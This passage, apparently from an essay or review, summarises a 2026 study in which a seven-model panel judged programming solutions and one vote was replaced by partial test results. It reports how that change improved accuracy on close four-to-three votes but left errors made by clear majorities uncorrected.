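A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement is more promising, and code allows one because it can be run. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 solutions to programming problems. A solution counted as right if it passed a full set of tests. Shu then replaced one model's vote with the result of running about 20% of those tests.

The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, even though the effective number of votes fell slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points in the 16.2% of cases that the models had decided by four votes to three. It didn't change in the other cases, because changing one vote can't overturn a majority of five to two or more. Shu argues that the effective number of votes doesn't show this kind of benefit because it is an average over all cases.

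The close votes also show where an expensive check is worth paying for. When the tests decided those cases, every case got a verdict and 14.4% of the verdicts were wrong. That is nearly as low as the 13.6% error rate the system would have had on the remaining cases if it had abstained on the close ones.

The tests never rejected a right solution, because code that passes the full set of tests must also pass any part of it. The panel rejected a third of the right solutions in the close votes. Unlike the tests, a web search or a second database could reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones. The tests' success didn't depend on their errors being unusually independent. Simulated checks with the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors raised accuracy in the close votes by even more, 14.6 points on average.

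Settling the close votes also could not correct most of the panel's errors. Of its 569 wrong verdicts, 370 had a majority of at least five to two, including the cases where most of the models shared a mistake. Outside the close votes, the panel approved 39% of the faulty solutions. Correcting such errors requires a check that can overrule a clear majority. When the partial tests alone decided every case, they were right 87.6% of the time, more often than the panel was with or without their help.
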